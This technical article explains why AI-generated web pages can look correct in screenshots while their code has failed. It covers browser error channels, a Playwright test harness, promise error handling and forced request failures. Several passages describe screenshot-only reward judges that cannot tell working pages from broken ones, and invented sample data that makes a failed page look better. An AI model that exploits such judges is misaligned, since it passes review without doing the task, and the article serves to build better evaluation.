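# Silent runtime failures in AI-generated web apps

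## How a page can look right after its code has failed

A silent runtime failure is a fault that occurs while a web page runs in the browser but does not show in a screenshot taken at the moment of judging. The heading, pictures and buttons are in the right places, but some of the code behind them has stopped working. Such faults are as old as web programming, but they matter more now because large language models write whole web applications from a short description, and the people and programs that check the results often judge them from a screenshot.

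### From code to pixels

A page reaches the browser as text in three languages. HTML holds the content and its structure, CSS sets its appearance, and JavaScript, a programming language, controls its behaviour. *Populating the page*, from MDN's reference for web developers, describes how the browser turns this text into a picture. The browser parses the HTML into a tree of elements, called the DOM, and the CSS into a second tree of style rules. It combines the two into a render tree, which leaves out elements that the page does not display. Layout then sets the size and position of every box, and painting converts the boxes into pixels.

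JavaScript changes what appears on the page by changing the DOM. A script can add a row to a list or rewrite a price, and the browser then redoes the layout and repaints the page where needed. In many modern applications the HTML arrives nearly empty and scripts build almost everything the user sees.

A browser can draw a control, such as a button, from its element and style alone, without the function that should run on a click. MDN points out that even a working page may not respond as soon as it appears, because the browser may still be running a large script.

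### Why an error leaves the picture in place

The browser runs a page's JavaScript in short tasks, for example when a script loads, the user clicks or data arrive from a server. WHATWG's *Web application APIs*, a chapter of the standard that defines HTML, requires browsers to use an event loop to coordinate scripts, user interaction, rendering and networking. While the page is open, the loop starts the next waiting task whenever the current one finishes, according to the tutorial site W3Schools. An event handler is the function that a page runs when a user clicks, types or submits.

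When code tries to do something impossible, such as reading the price of a product that does not exist, it throws an exception. According to MDN's *throw*, the current function stops at that line and control passes to the first catch block, a piece of code for dealing with errors, among the functions that called it. If none of them has a catch block, "the program will terminate", which on a web page means that only the one script or handler the browser had started ends. The page's other code can still run.

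In a 2013 discussion on a W3C mailing list, a correspondent described what happens when an event handler throws an exception. The browser calls the handler as if no other code had called it, the exception ends that call, the browser queues the error for printing, and the code that triggered the event carries on. Anne van Kesteren, an editor of web standards, confirmed that the error reaches the window's error event and did not find it confusing that the error never reaches the caller. makandra's *Error handling in DOM event listeners* shows that when one event has two handlers, the second runs even if the first throws an exception.

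An exception doesn't undo earlier work. Suppose a script draws a header and a list of products, then throws before it connects the search box to its handler. The header, list and search box all stay in the DOM, and the browser keeps displaying them.

Some errors occur even later, often after the page has drawn itself. A promise is a JavaScript object that represents a result that will arrive later, such as a server's reply, or the error that arrives instead. Promises run their follow-up code only after the code that created that follow-up has exited, as MDN's *Using microtasks in JavaScript with queueMicrotask()* describes, and a server's reply may take much longer. A promise that ends in an error with no code to handle it is called an unhandled promise rejection.

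Browsers record many of these failures in two logs. The console log lists messages from a page, including errors the page did not handle. Under the WHATWG standard, an uncaught exception can trigger an error event, and the browser can report the error to the console unless the page cancels that event. Promise rejections have their own events. The network log lists every request the page made, with its status code or reason for failure. Both logs are in the browser's developer tools, outside the page, so an ordinary screenshot of the page shows neither.

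### What a screenshot records

A screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels from one moment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMLCure*, a system for testing and repairing generated pages, write a screenshot-based verdict as

ŷ = f(I(s₁), …, I(sₖ))

Here s₁ to sₖ are the sampled browser states, I(s) is the frame on the screen in state s, f is the judge (typically a model that can read images) and ŷ is its verdict. A consistent judge therefore has to give a working page and a broken page the same verdict if they produce the same frames in the sampled states.

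Two pages can look the same but differ in code that nobody has triggered, in the requests they send to servers, and in whether their buttons are connected to their handlers. They can also differ in any application state that the page doesn't display. State means the values the application holds in memory, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

A screenshot taken after a click helps, but it often shows only that the expected change did not happen. *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes: the click never reached its handler, the handler sent no request, the server sent back the wrong reply, or the state changed correctly but the page failed to redraw. These failures look similar from the outside but need different repairs.

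Taking more frames catches only faults that appear without user input. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) captures each page after loading, one second later and two seconds later. This is enough to reveal a page that goes blank after a second, but not a fault triggered by pressing a button. Frames captured during actual use would catch more, if they include the right part of the screen. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for generated pages, gives the example of a cart update that does not change the total price. A judge could spot this in a frame if the total is visible and the judge adds up the prices.

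### Which failures are silent

A build error means the application failed to compile or bundle, so it never runs and there is no working page to screenshot. A blank page may well come from a runtime error, but anyone looking at the page can see that something failed. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) puts blank or unloaded pages in their own category and attributes many of one model's cases to start-up code that aborts before a test can begin. A visible layout fault, such as text that spills over the element next to it, can appear even when the code runs without error.

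*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure when scoring generated sites. A site that does not compile or launch gets zero for both function and appearance. If only some parts render, the judge assesses the appearance of those parts. A site that renders and then crashes during use keeps the visual score from its first render, but loses functional marks for whatever the crash made untestable. Only this last kind of failure can be silent, because a screenshot taken before the crash shows a page that looks normal.

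The definition of a silent failure should therefore state when the page is judged, because a fault can be silent in one frame and obvious in the next. A faulty handler that nobody has used yet is a borderline case. Strictly, the page has a defect but does not fail until someone clicks. This distinction makes no practical difference to someone judging the page from a screenshot taken before the click.

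Whether a fault shows in the picture and whether it leaves an entry in a log are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Logged | Unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A photograph's file is missing. The page shows a broken-image icon, and the network log has the failed request. | Two lines of text overlap. The CSS is valid, so the browser has no error to report. |
| Invisible | A click handler throws. The button looks the same, and the console log has an uncaught exception. | A style rule stops a button from receiving clicks. The button looks the same, and no error occurs. |

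Everything in the lower row is a silent runtime failure. The unlogged example there comes from Lei and colleagues, who plant defects in working pages and ask models to repair them. One kind of defect uses the CSS setting "pointer-events: none", which makes the mouse pass through an element. The browser is following the rule correctly, so it logs no error. The result is an inert control, meaning a button, link or field that looks right but does nothing when someone uses it, whether or not there is an error.

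So a page can be broken even when its log is empty, and an entry in the log doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the page. The scoring guide in *Cookie-Bench* (2026) suggests deducting at least two points for a console error that comes with an observable malfunction. It deducts nothing when a web font or the browser tab icon fails to load and the page handles the failure gracefully.

### One shop page, four faults

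Consider a small online shop that sells mugs. Its page has four parts that matter here.

A shop's page lists six mugs with prices. The HTML contains a saved copy of the list, and after the page opens, JavaScript requests the current list from the shop's server and updates anything that has changed. Each mug has an "Add to cart" button, whose handler puts the mug in the cart and raises a counter in the corner from 0 to 1. A line near the top gives the delivery time, "Order now, arrives Thursday by 14:00". The server writes that line into the HTML, and the browser code then takes over the HTML and attaches the event handlers, a step called hydration. The main photograph, at the top of the page, is a large picture of a blue mug.

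When the page works, a screenshot taken just after loading shows the blue mug, the delivery line, six products with their buttons, and a cart counter at 0. Each of the following faults can occur without changing that screenshot.

- The request for the current product list fails, and no code handles the error. The six mugs from the saved copy stay on the screen.
- The "Add to cart" handler throws when someone clicks. The button keeps its colour and label, and the counter stays at 0.
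- The server's delivery time and the one that the browser code works out disagree, which is a hydration mismatch. The page still has a neat line with a believable time in it.
- The main photograph fails to load, and the page displays a fallback, meaning substitute content or data for whatever did not arrive.

The delivery line looks exactly as it did before only if the server's time stays on the screen, and the photograph only if its substitute is a copy of the same picture. Otherwise one plausible time or picture replaces another, and only a judge who knew the intended one could tell it was wrong. The four faults can also occur together without making the screenshot look any worse. The customer would then see out-of-date prices, have no way to buy, and perhaps read the wrong delivery time under a picture of a different mug.

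### When the judge sees only images

A person who tries to buy a mug will soon notice the dead button, but a model that judges the page only from a picture cannot. Such models now help to train the models that write web pages. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a score called the reward determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. In the training method *BoT-GRPO* (2026), part of the reward comes from a judge that receives a screenshot of the page and the user's prompt. It never receives the source code, so that its score stays independent of a separate judge that reads the code. This is a reasonable design for rating layout, colour and typography, but the working shop page and the broken one look the same in a screenshot, so this judge's part of the reward cannot favour the one that works.

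A judge that also reads the source code misses fewer of these failures, but it still misses some. ReLook's judge reads the code along with three screenshots, but the rule that sets the reward to zero applies only when a required screenshot is invalid, for instance because the page failed to render. An exception that doesn't change how the page looks does not trigger the rule. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a judge that works from the code and a text outline of the rendered page. That judge can give an interface a high score even when its controls cannot submit the values the user intended.

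Scores based on screenshots can still help train a model to produce working pages. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a screenshot-based reward, and its accuracy on tests that operate the finished page rose from 26.1% to 38.8%. Build failures also fell by almost 15 percentage points, so part of the gain probably came from more pages running at all. Accuracy reached 41.8% with a reward that combined appearance, build and runtime results, and interaction tests. The researchers found that rewarding appearance alone made pages look better without guaranteeing correct behaviour, while rewarding interaction tests alone tended to produce bare pages that worked.

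AI-generated web apps can look good even when most of their interactions fail. On one set of tasks in *WebRISE*, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 for visual quality, but only 15.5% of the required responses to user actions worked. Stronger and newer systems show a smaller gap. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 coding agents on building applications from design drawings, and 13 scored lower on making web controls work than on placing them correctly.

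Some training methods already reward more than appearance. *WebGen-R1* (2026) combines an appearance score with one based on the running site's logs. This kind of reward can reflect an exception that no screenshot shows, as long as the page throws it while the logs are being recorded.

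## What the browser records and how to capture it

A browser reports a page's errors through separate channels: events that code inside the page can listen for, messages in the console log and entries in the network log. Each channel misses some faults. A test harness is the program that opens a generated app in a browser, operates it and records what happens. The number of faults it finds depends on which channels it listens to and when it starts listening.

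A harness can capture browser events from inside the page, by adding its own JavaScript, or from outside, through an automation protocol. The Chrome DevTools Protocol connects outside tools to browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. WebDriver BiDi is a newer W3C standard that works across browsers. Selenium, a browser automation project that helped create the standard, describes it in *WebDriver BiDi* as the replacement for Chrome's protocol, which Selenium now supports only temporarily. Playwright, an automation library from Microsoft, has its own events for the same purposes.

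### Uncaught exceptions

When an exception goes uncaught, the browser fires an "error" event on the window, the JavaScript object that represents the open page. According to MDN's *Window*, a handler can read the message, the script's address, the line and column, and usually the error object itself from the event. The event covers errors thrown while the page loads or inside event handlers.

Outside the page, the matching event in Chrome's protocol is exceptionThrown. Chromium's protocol definition gives it similar fields and, where available, a stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the error). Playwright's version, "pageerror", covers one browser tab, so a harness that clicks a link opening a second tab needs another listener there. Alternatively, the "weberror" event in Playwright's *WebError* covers a whole browser context, which is a group of tabs that share one session.

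A page can keep its own exceptions out of the console by returning true from its window.onerror handler, although the script still stops. A generated page might do this to show a more polite error message. An error listener that the harness installed earlier inside the page still receives the event, because returning true only stops the browser's own report.

Generated pages often load libraries from public servers on other sites. When one of these scripts throws an error, a listener in the page may receive only "Script error." with no line number. Sentry's *What is "Script Error"?* explains that browsers withhold the details so that one site's code cannot leak sensitive information to another's. The listener can get the details if the page adds crossorigin="anonymous" to the script tag and the other server sends a header that permits sharing. The browser's console usually has the full message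 even without these changes, which is one reason to capture errors from outside the page as well.

Web workers, scripts that run on a background thread, have their own error event. According to MDN's *WorkerGlobalScope*, it fires on the worker's global object, so a harness for pages with workers should listen there too.

### Unhandled promise rejections

The window's "error" event covers only exceptions thrown synchronously, during the call itself. When a promise rejection goes unhandled, the browser fires "unhandledrejection" instead. According to MDN, this includes an uncaught throw inside an async function, which returns a promise and can pause while it waits for one. Code that loads data is usually async, as are many click handlers, so a harness that listens only for "error" misses a large share of ordinary application faults.

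The event includes the promise and a reason. The reason is often an error object with a stack trace, but MDN notes that it can be any value. If code rejects with the string "failed", the harness receives only that word. The page can cancel the event to keep the rejection out of the console, and rejections from another site's scripts don't fire it.

Some entries turn out to be false alarms. Code can attach a handler to a rejected promise after the browser has reported it as unhandled, and the browser then fires a second event, "rejectionhandled", as MDN describes. Chrome's protocol has a matching event, exceptionRevoked, which includes the number of the exception it withdraws. Playwright's page events include no equivalent, so a harness built on them keeps the original entry.

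Playwright reports unhandled rejections through the "pageerror" event, which can confuse people used to seeing them in the console panel. In the Stack Overflow thread *how to detect uncaught in promise typeerror in playwright*, a developer collecting console errors captured an "Uncaught (in promise)" error only after adding a listener for page errors.

### Console messages

The console log contains messages from page code, which calls functions such as console.log and console.error, and messages from the browser itself. Chrome's protocol reports the two kinds separately. The consoleAPICalled event reports each of the page's calls with its type, arguments and time. The browser's own messages arrive as log entries, each with a source (such as network, security or deprecation), a severity, a text and, where one exists, the identifier of the related request.

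WebDriver BiDi's log.entryAdded event covers console calls and unhandled JavaScript errors, and marks each entry as "console" or "javascript". Separate network events report failed requests. MDN's *log.entryAdded event* warns that the format of the text depends on the browser and that tests should not rely on it. A harness that sorts errors by matching phrases in that text may therefore work in Chrome but miscount errors in Firefox.

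An exception that the page's own code catches appears in the console only if that code logs it. A catch block that just returns an empty list adds nothing to the console. If the block calls `console.log("could not load products")`, the entry has the level "info", so a harness that keeps only errors and warnings discards it. Chrome's debugger can be set to pause the page on caught exceptions too, but many libraries throw and catch exceptions in normal operation, and each one would stop the page. This makes the setting more suitable for examining one page closely than for checking thousands.

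The build also affects what the browser records. React, a widely used JavaScript library for building interfaces, prints detailed warnings in its development build, often naming the component at fault. The production build omits most of these warnings and shortens many error messages to a numbered code. In development, React's strict mode also runs some start-up code twice, so one failing request may appear twice in the network log. Some development servers cover the page with an error panel after an uncaught exception, which makes visible a fault that would be silent in production. Error counts can be compared between apps only if all the apps use the same kind of build.

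### Images, scripts and stylesheets that do not load

When an image fails to load, the browser fires an "error" event at the image element. MDN's *GlobalEventHandlers.onerror* states that these events do not bubble, meaning that they do not travel up from the element through its ancestors to the window. A normal listener on the window therefore won't receive them, even though MDN's description of the window's error event mentions resources that fail to load. Error events on video and audio elements don't bubble either, according to MDN's *HTMLMediaElement*.

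A capturing listener gets round this. It runs during the capture stage, when an event travels down from the window before reaching its target. Developers discussing Firefox's test harness on Mozilla's bug tracker saw the same behaviour as a possible problem, because they wanted script errors and worried that a capturing listener would start reporting image errors too.

The element's error event has no message or status code, so the harness still needs the network log to identify the cause. However, the event sometimes fires when the network log shows a successful request. Servers for single-page applications often answer any unknown path with the app's main HTML file and the status 200, "OK". If the shop's photograph is missing from such a server, the log records a success, but the browser cannot display HTML as an image and fires the error event.

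### Failed requests and error responses

The word "failed" has a narrow meaning in browser automation. Playwright's *Page* says that the "requestfailed" event fires only when the browser cannot get an HTTP response, for example because of a network error or a timeout. A request that gets a "404 Not Found" or "500 Internal Server Error" response has therefore succeeded at the network level. The order of events described in Playwright's *Request* gives the following combinations.

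| What happens | "response" | "requestfinished" | "requestfailed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server sends the data with status 200 | yes | yes | no |
| The server replies with 404 or 500 | yes | yes | no |
| The server redirects to another address | yes | yes, then a new request begins | no |
| No reply arrives | no | no | yes |
| The reply starts, then the connection breaks | yes | no | yes |

To catch a 404 or 500, a harness has to check each response for a status of 400 or above. This includes the response for the page itself, because Playwright's goto function, which opens an address, throws an error if the server is unreachable but returns normally if the server answers with an error page.

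Even developers of browser tools can miss HTTP errors. ScreenshotOne, a screenshot service, had an option to reject a screenshot when a request failed, but Krasun reports in *Improved failed request detection* that it originally detected only network-level failures. If a server returned an error for a stylesheet or image, the customer could still get a screenshot with that piece missing. The option now also checks for HTTP statuses from 400 to 599.

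Chrome's protocol reports requests that fail at the network level in an event named loadingFailed. According to Chromium, the event includes an error text, the type of resource, whether the request was cancelled, and any reason the browser blocked it. One such reason is CORS, the rules that stop a page from reading another site's reply unless that site permits it. A cancelled request may be harmless, as when a search box drops an old query because the user typed another letter.

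A server can also send status 200 with "database unavailable" in the body, and only a harness that reads the body will detect the error. A request that is still waiting when the recording stops has neither finished nor failed, so the harness has to compare the requests that started with those that ended.

A single fault can also leave several entries. When a server answers 404 for a missing picture, the harness may record the response, the browser's "Failed to load resource" message, and the element's error event. A user's log in the Grafana forum thread *Xk6 Browser v0.5.0 How to ignore http error on the page* shows this message for a missing tab icon, with its source marked as the network. Counting every entry would overstate the number of faults, so it is safer to group entries by URL first.

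### When to start listening

A listener receives only events that happen after it is attached. Much of a page's code runs within the first second, so a harness that opens the page and then adds its listeners can miss a start-up exception. Attaching listeners outside the page before calling goto avoids this. Playwright's addInitScript can add listeners inside the page in time, because it runs a script after the browser has created the document but before any of the page's own scripts.

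Some tools keep a backlog of recent events, which helps when a tool attaches late. Playwright can return up to 200 recent page errors, 200 console messages and 100 requests. Chrome's protocol sends the log entries collected so far when a tool switches the log on. Moura (2024), in *[WebDriver][BiDi] Implement log events buffering*, a request to add a buffer of unsent log events to the WebKit browser engine, quotes the part of the BiDi standard that provides for one. Browsers may limit the buffer's size and drop the oldest events first. A page that prints a warning on every animation frame could fill a backlog of 200 in a few seconds and push out the start-up error that explains the rest, so attaching early is safer than relying on a backlog.

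### A small harness

The following Playwright program attaches its listeners, opens the shop page, waits, clicks the first "Add to cart" button and waits again. It tags each entry it records with the name of the preceding action.

```js
import { chromium } from 'playwright';

const log = [];
let action = 'load';
const sentDuring = new WeakMap();
const path = address => new URL(address).pathname;
const record = (channel, detail, tag = action) =>
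  log.push({ tag, channel, detail });

const browser = await chromium.launch();
const page = await browser.newPage();
page.setDefaultTimeout(10000);

// Attach the listeners before the page opens.
page.on('pageerror', e => record('exception', String(e)));
page.on('console', m => {
  if (['error', 'warning'].includes(m.type())) record('console', m.text());
});
page.on('request', r => sentDuring.set(r, action));
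page.on('response', r =>
  record('response', r.status() + ' ' + path(r.url()), sentDuring.get(r.request())));
page.on('requestfailed', r =>
  record('failed', r.failure().errorText + ' ' + path(r.url()), sentDuring.get(r)));

// Inside the page, catch load errors that do not bubble.
await page.addInitScript(() => {
  window.addEventListener('error', e => {
    if (e.target !== window)
      console.error('Did not load: ' + (e.target.src || e.target.href));
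  }, true);
});

async function step(name, run) {
  action = name;
  try {
    await run();
    await page.waitForTimeout(1000);
    const count = await page.getByTestId('cart-count').textContent();
    record('state', 'cart counter ' + count);
  } catch (e) {
    record('harness', e.message);
  }
}

await step('load', () => page.goto(process.argv[2]));
await step('click Add to cart', () =>
  page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to cart' }).first().click());

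for (const e of log)
  console.log(e.tag.padEnd(18) + e.channel.padEnd(10) + e.detail);
await browser.close();
```

If the shop works, and its HTML labels the counter "cart-count" for testing, the output looks like this:

```
load              response  200 /
load              response  200 /styles.css
load              response  200 /app.js
load              response  200 /images/blue-mug.jpg
load              response  200 /api/products
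load              state     cart counter 0
click Add to cart state     cart counter 1
```

The harness records successful responses as well as errors because a missing line can be informative. If the /api/products line were absent, either the page never requested the current list or the server had not answered when the recording stopped, and neither problem might appear in any error channel. The harness also records "state" lines because, when an inert control causes no error, the only sign is a counter that stays at 0.

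Tags show whether a fault was there from the start or was triggered by a click. Without them, a developer or a model repairing the page would have to guess which control to look at. The simplest method is to tag each entry with the action that is current when it arrives, but this can mislabel errors from slow requests. Suppose the page requests its products while loading, and the server takes three seconds to reply with a 500. By then the harness has clicked "Add to cart", so the error would be attributed to the button. The program avoids this by recording the current action when each request starts and tagging the reply with that action.

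Exceptions are harder to trace. If the slow reply makes the page's code throw, the exception arrives after the click and gets the click's tag. Chrome's protocol has an experimental field that links an exception to a network request, but the harness here doesn't use it. Waiting longer between steps makes these mix-ups rarer but slows the whole run.

The one-second wait goes against Playwright's documentation, which discourages fixed waits in tests because they make results unreliable. The documentation also discourages waiting until the network is quiet, and recommends waiting for a visible sign of success, such as the counter reaching 1. That works well for testing an app that should work, but a harness that looks for faults can't wait for success alone, because a broken page may never show it and an error can still occur after the counter changes. A sensible compromise is to wait for the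 expected change up to a time limit, then keep listening for errors a little longer.

The harness can also create false symptoms. If no dialog listener is registered, Playwright dismisses dialogs automatically. A working "Clear cart" button that opens an "Are you sure?" confirmation would then appear to do nothing, because dismissing the dialog cancels the action. The harness should explicitly accept or dismiss each dialog and record which it did.

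### Why opening the page is not enough

If the program stopped after its first step, it would still catch a script that throws during start-up and a request that fails while the page loads. It could not catch an exception in the "Add to cart" handler, because that code would not have run yet.

When the page loads, the browser parses a button's click handler and attaches it to the button. Parsing catches syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. It doesn't check whether a variable has a value or whether an object has the function that the handler calls, because JavaScript looks these up only when the line runs. If the handler calls cart.addItem and the cart has no addItem, the page loads normally and the console stays empty until someone clicks the button. An example in Selenium's documentation attaches a listener for exceptions, opens a test page, clicks a button, and then waits up to five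 seconds for the exception.

Clicking every button once exposes some faults, but others appear only after a particular sequence of actions. A "Remove" button may work when the cart holds two mugs and throw an error when it holds one. A page with ten controls has 1,000 possible sequences of three actions if all the controls stay available. No harness tries every sequence on a large app, so the number of faults it records is a minimum. Two harnesses that click different controls can also report different error rates for the same page.

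## Data requests that fail without a handler

The shop page requests its current product list as soon as it opens, so a harness can observe the request without clicking anything. The request can fail for many reasons, such as a lost connection or a crashed database.

### From the call to the drawn list

A simple version of the shop's loading code has one function:

```js
async function loadProducts() {
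  const response = await fetch('/api/products');
  const data = await response.json();
  drawList(data.products);
}

loadProducts();
```

The browser's fetch function starts the request and immediately returns a promise, which fulfils if the result arrives and rejects if there is an error. At the first await, loadProducts pauses and returns control to the code that called it, so the page can keep drawing and responding to clicks.

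When the server's status code and headers arrive, the promise fulfils with a response object and the function resumes. The body may still be arriving, so response.json() returns another promise. The method reads the rest of the body and parses it as JSON, a text format for data. Then drawList replaces the six saved mugs on the screen with the six current ones.

Only that last call changes the picture. If anything before it throws, the function ends and the saved copy stays in place.

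### Where the error appears

The promise from fetch rejects when the request itself fails, for example because of a network error or a badly formed address. According to MDN, it does not reject when the server replies with an error status such as 404 or 504. The code has to check for those by reading the response's "status" property or its "ok" property, which is true for statuses from 200 to 299. The function above checks neither, so it treats an error reply as a product list and may or may not throw an error on a later line.

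| What comes back | Where loadProducts stops | Error in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | fetch | TypeError: Failed to fetch |
| Status 500 with an HTML error page | response.json() | SyntaxError: Unexpected token '<' |
| Status 500 with `{"error": "database unavailable"}` | drawList | TypeError: Cannot read properties of undefined |
| Status 500 with `{"products": []}` | It runs to the end | None |

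In *Implement error handling when using the Fetch API*, Hansa warns about what happens when a service that normally returns valid JSON goes down. The server responds with a 500 error and HTML instead of JSON, and the resulting parsing error breaks the page because no code handles it.

The resulting message is misleading. The '<' is the first character of the HTML error page, but the stack trace points to a line of browser code that works when the server responds correctly. A developer or model with only the console log might start rewriting the parser. The 500 in the network log shows that the failure began on the server.

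The message "Failed to fetch" doesn't identify the cause. The same type of error can come from a lost connection, a username and password in the address, or a policy that blocks the request. An invalid address may leave no entry in the network log because the browser never sends the request.

### When a rejection counts as unhandled

The last line of the shop's code calls loadProducts() and ignores the promise it returns, so any error in the function becomes an unhandled promise rejection.

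The browser can't report a rejection immediately, because the program might attach a handler on the next line. According to DevPath's *Web Browsers and Unhandled Rejections*, the browser fires "unhandledrejection" if no handler has run within one turn of the event loop. It checks after finishing the current task and the promise callbacks queued behind it.

One turn of the event loop is much shorter than a typical network request, which can cause false alarms. Archibald's *The gotcha of unhandled promise rejections* gives the example of a page that fetches several chapters in parallel, then waits for them in a loop, in reading order. If chapter three fails while the code is still waiting for chapter one, nothing is handling chapter three's promise yet, so the browser reports the rejection as unhandled. The code may still handle the error when it gets to chapter three. But if chapter one also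 fails, the loop ends before reaching chapter three.

A test harness can distinguish promise rejections that are handled late from those that are never handled by keeping a list inside the page. Google Chrome's *Promise Rejection Events Sample* adds each unhandled rejection to a list and removes it if "rejectionhandled" fires later. The list makes up for Playwright's lack of an event that reports late handling.

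Some code looks as if it handles the error but doesn't:

```js
try {
  loadProducts();
} catch (error) {
  showMessage('Could not load the products.');
}
```

`loadProducts()` returns a promise almost immediately, and the program leaves the try block before that promise rejects, so the catch block never runs. Using `await loadProducts()` inside an async function fixes this because the function stays in the try block until the promise fulfils or rejects. Using `return loadProducts()` without `await` leaves the problem in place, because the function exits the block as soon as it has the promise.

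A missing `await` can also produce a wrong answer with no error. Suppose `isInStock` is an async function that checks with the server whether a mug is in stock, and the page runs `if (isInStock(mug))`. The condition tests the promise instead of its result, and JavaScript treats every promise as true. Every mug therefore appears to be in stock, and if the requests succeed, the browser and server logs look normal.

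A React error boundary is a component that shows substitute content when a component inside it fails to render. React calls the components itself, so it can catch the errors they throw. A failed request usually rejects after React has finished rendering, in code that React did not call, so the boundary around the product list never shows its message. Developers can make the boundary catch the error by storing it and throwing it again during the next render. React 19's "use" function does much the same for a promise that a component passes to it.

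One missing handler can affect several parts of a page. Promise.all combines many promises into one, which rejects as soon as any of them does. *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (2026) describes an AI agent that loses the results of all its completed sub-tasks because of one temporary server error. If the shop used Promise.all to fetch products, stock levels and reviews, a failed request for reviews could also leave the old product list on the screen.

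### Failures that pass a screenshot

This React component draws the product list. The useState call sets its starting value, and useEffect sends the request after the component first appears.

```jsx
function ProductList() {
  const [products, setProducts] = useState([]);

  useEffect(() => {
    fetch('/api/products')
      .then(response => response.json())
      .then(data => setProducts(data.products));
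  }, []);

  if (products.length === 0) return <p>No products yet.</p>;
  return <ul>{products.map(p => <li key={p.id}>{p.name}</li>)}</ul>;
}
```

If the server replies with a 500 and an HTML error page, setProducts never runs. The list stays empty and the page reads "No products yet.", which would be the right message for a shop that hasn't opened. Leaving out the successful requests, the harness from the previous section would record something like this:

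```
load              response  500 /api/products
load              console   Failed to load resource: the server responded
                            with a status of 500 (Internal Server Error)
load              exception SyntaxError: Unexpected token '<',
                            "<!DOCTYPE "... is not valid JSON
```

The effect of the missing check depends on the form of the server's error. If the 500 comes with a JSON error message, parsing succeeds and the component sets its products to undefined. Reading the length of undefined then throws an error during rendering. Without an error boundary, React removes the whole app from the page, so users see a blank screen instead of a believable empty shop.

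**Sample data that stays.** A developer or model may want the page to have something to show immediately, and change one line:

```js
const [products, setProducts] = useState(sampleMugs);
```

In this version, the failed request leaves six invented mugs and prices on the screen. The logs are the same as for the empty list, but the screenshot looks better. No code catches the error, so the exception still appears in the console. Code that catches the error and then inserts invented data can keep the exception out of the console too.

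**A save that fails after the page reports success.** Suppose the shop also has a "Save for later" button:

```js
saveButton.addEventListener('click', () => {
  fetch('/api/saved', { method: 'POST', body: JSON.stringify(mug) });
  message.textContent = 'Saved for later';
});
```

The message appears before the server has answered. Many good apps do this on purpose to feel fast, but they undo the change if the server refuses it. This one doesn't, and a 500 leaves only two entries:

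```
click Save        response  500 /api/saved
click Save        console   Failed to load resource: the server responded
                            with a status of 500 (Internal Server Error)
```

There is no exception, because fetch fulfilled its promise and no code checked the response. A harness that counts only uncaught exceptions and unhandled rejections would report no errors. If the connection had failed instead, the log would contain a failed request and an unhandled "TypeError: Failed to fetch".

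Even a screenshot taken after the click shows what the user should see, so a tester working from pictures would have to reload the page and look for the saved mug to find the fault. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web apps that coding agents keep changing, has a broader category for actions that an app accepts without updating its state.

An endless loading indicator is easier to find than an empty list. The code shows a spinner before the request and removes it after drawing the list, so an error in between leaves the spinner turning. One second after loading, the page could just be on a slow connection, but after 30 seconds it looks broken. If the server returns a 500 error with an HTML page, the logs match those of the empty list. If the server never answers, the logs may show only the start of the request, with no response or error.

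Hansa recommends that the catch block remove the spinner, explain what went wrong and offer a "Try again" button. A finally block can also remove the spinner, since it runs whether or not the code threw an error. But if the app doesn't also show an error message, this makes the fault harder to see, because "No products yet." replaces the spinner.

### Making requests fail on purpose

A catch block runs only after an error. When every request succeeds, a page with a correct handler runs the same steps, looks the same and produces the same logs as a page without one. More clicks or screenshots cannot distinguish them, so the harness has to make requests fail.

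Playwright can intercept a request before it leaves the browser. Either of the following rules, added before the harness opens the page, breaks the product list:

```js
// The request gets no reply.
await page.route('**/api/products', route => route.abort());

// Or: the server appears to answer with an HTML error page.
await page.route('**/api/products', route => route.fulfill({
  status: 500,
  contentType: 'text/html',
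  body: '<!DOCTYPE html><h1>Internal Server Error</h1>'
}));
```

Tests with an aborted request and a 500 response are both worth running because they test different code. If the "Save for later" handler waited for fetch and caught rejections without checking the status, it would report an aborted request correctly but still display "Saved for later" after a 500.

Breaking one address at a time makes the results easier to interpret. Testing *e* addresses this way with *f* types of fault takes 1 + *ef* runs, including one without faults. The shop's product list and save request, with two faults each, take five runs. The save runs also need a click, since opening the page doesn't send a save request.

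Forced failures also make screenshots more useful. "No products yet." is ambiguous on an ordinary run, but it is wrong if the harness has just blocked a request that would have returned six mugs. Chrome prints "Failed to load resource" in the console for a forced 500 even if the page handles it, so the harness shouldn't deduct points for an error it caused. Better signs of good handling are a visible explanation, no false report of success, and a retry button that works once the harness stops blocking the request.

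Tests should also include unusual successful replies. *MockMaster* (2026) generates stand-in replies for the services that a server program depends on. In its experiments, varied successful replies could expose as many internal server errors as forced failures did. A smaller number of faults appeared only after a mix of successes and failures across several operations. The experiments tested server programs, but the same idea applies to the shop, where an empty list or a mug without a price could break code that handles a 500 error.

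*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests AI agents that operate websites by forcing failures. It puts a proxy between the agent and the site. The proxy decrypts the traffic, changes selected replies and encrypts them again, so the test requires no changes to the agent or the site. Researchers can choose the type of fault, the addresses it affects and how often it occurs.

Agents based on GPT-4o attempted three sets of web tasks. On the 660 tasks from WebArena, the agent succeeded 12.4% of the time through the proxy without faults, 5.3% with server errors and 3.7% with network errors. Telling it to refresh the page after a temporary error raised its success rate to 9.0% with server errors and 7.1% with network errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The method still works for any site that runs over a network, and it added about 10% to the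 running time.

WAREX measures whether an agent recovers from a bad page, but a test of a generated app needs to measure how well the app handles a bad response to a data request. Many of the faults in WAREX are also obvious, because the agent receives an error page instead of the site. To produce the silent failures described here, a tester would have the proxy interfere only with data requests and let the page itself load normally.

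Kara and colleagues also delayed JavaScript files by ten seconds, which left some images and buttons missing or broken. On one set of 112 tasks, GPT-4o, which saw screenshots, reloaded pages 46 times, while GPT-OSS, a smaller text-only model, reloaded them 15 times. The difference may partly reflect the models' general ability, but screenshots probably help when a failed load leaves part of the page visibly missing.

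### How often developers and models make these mistakes

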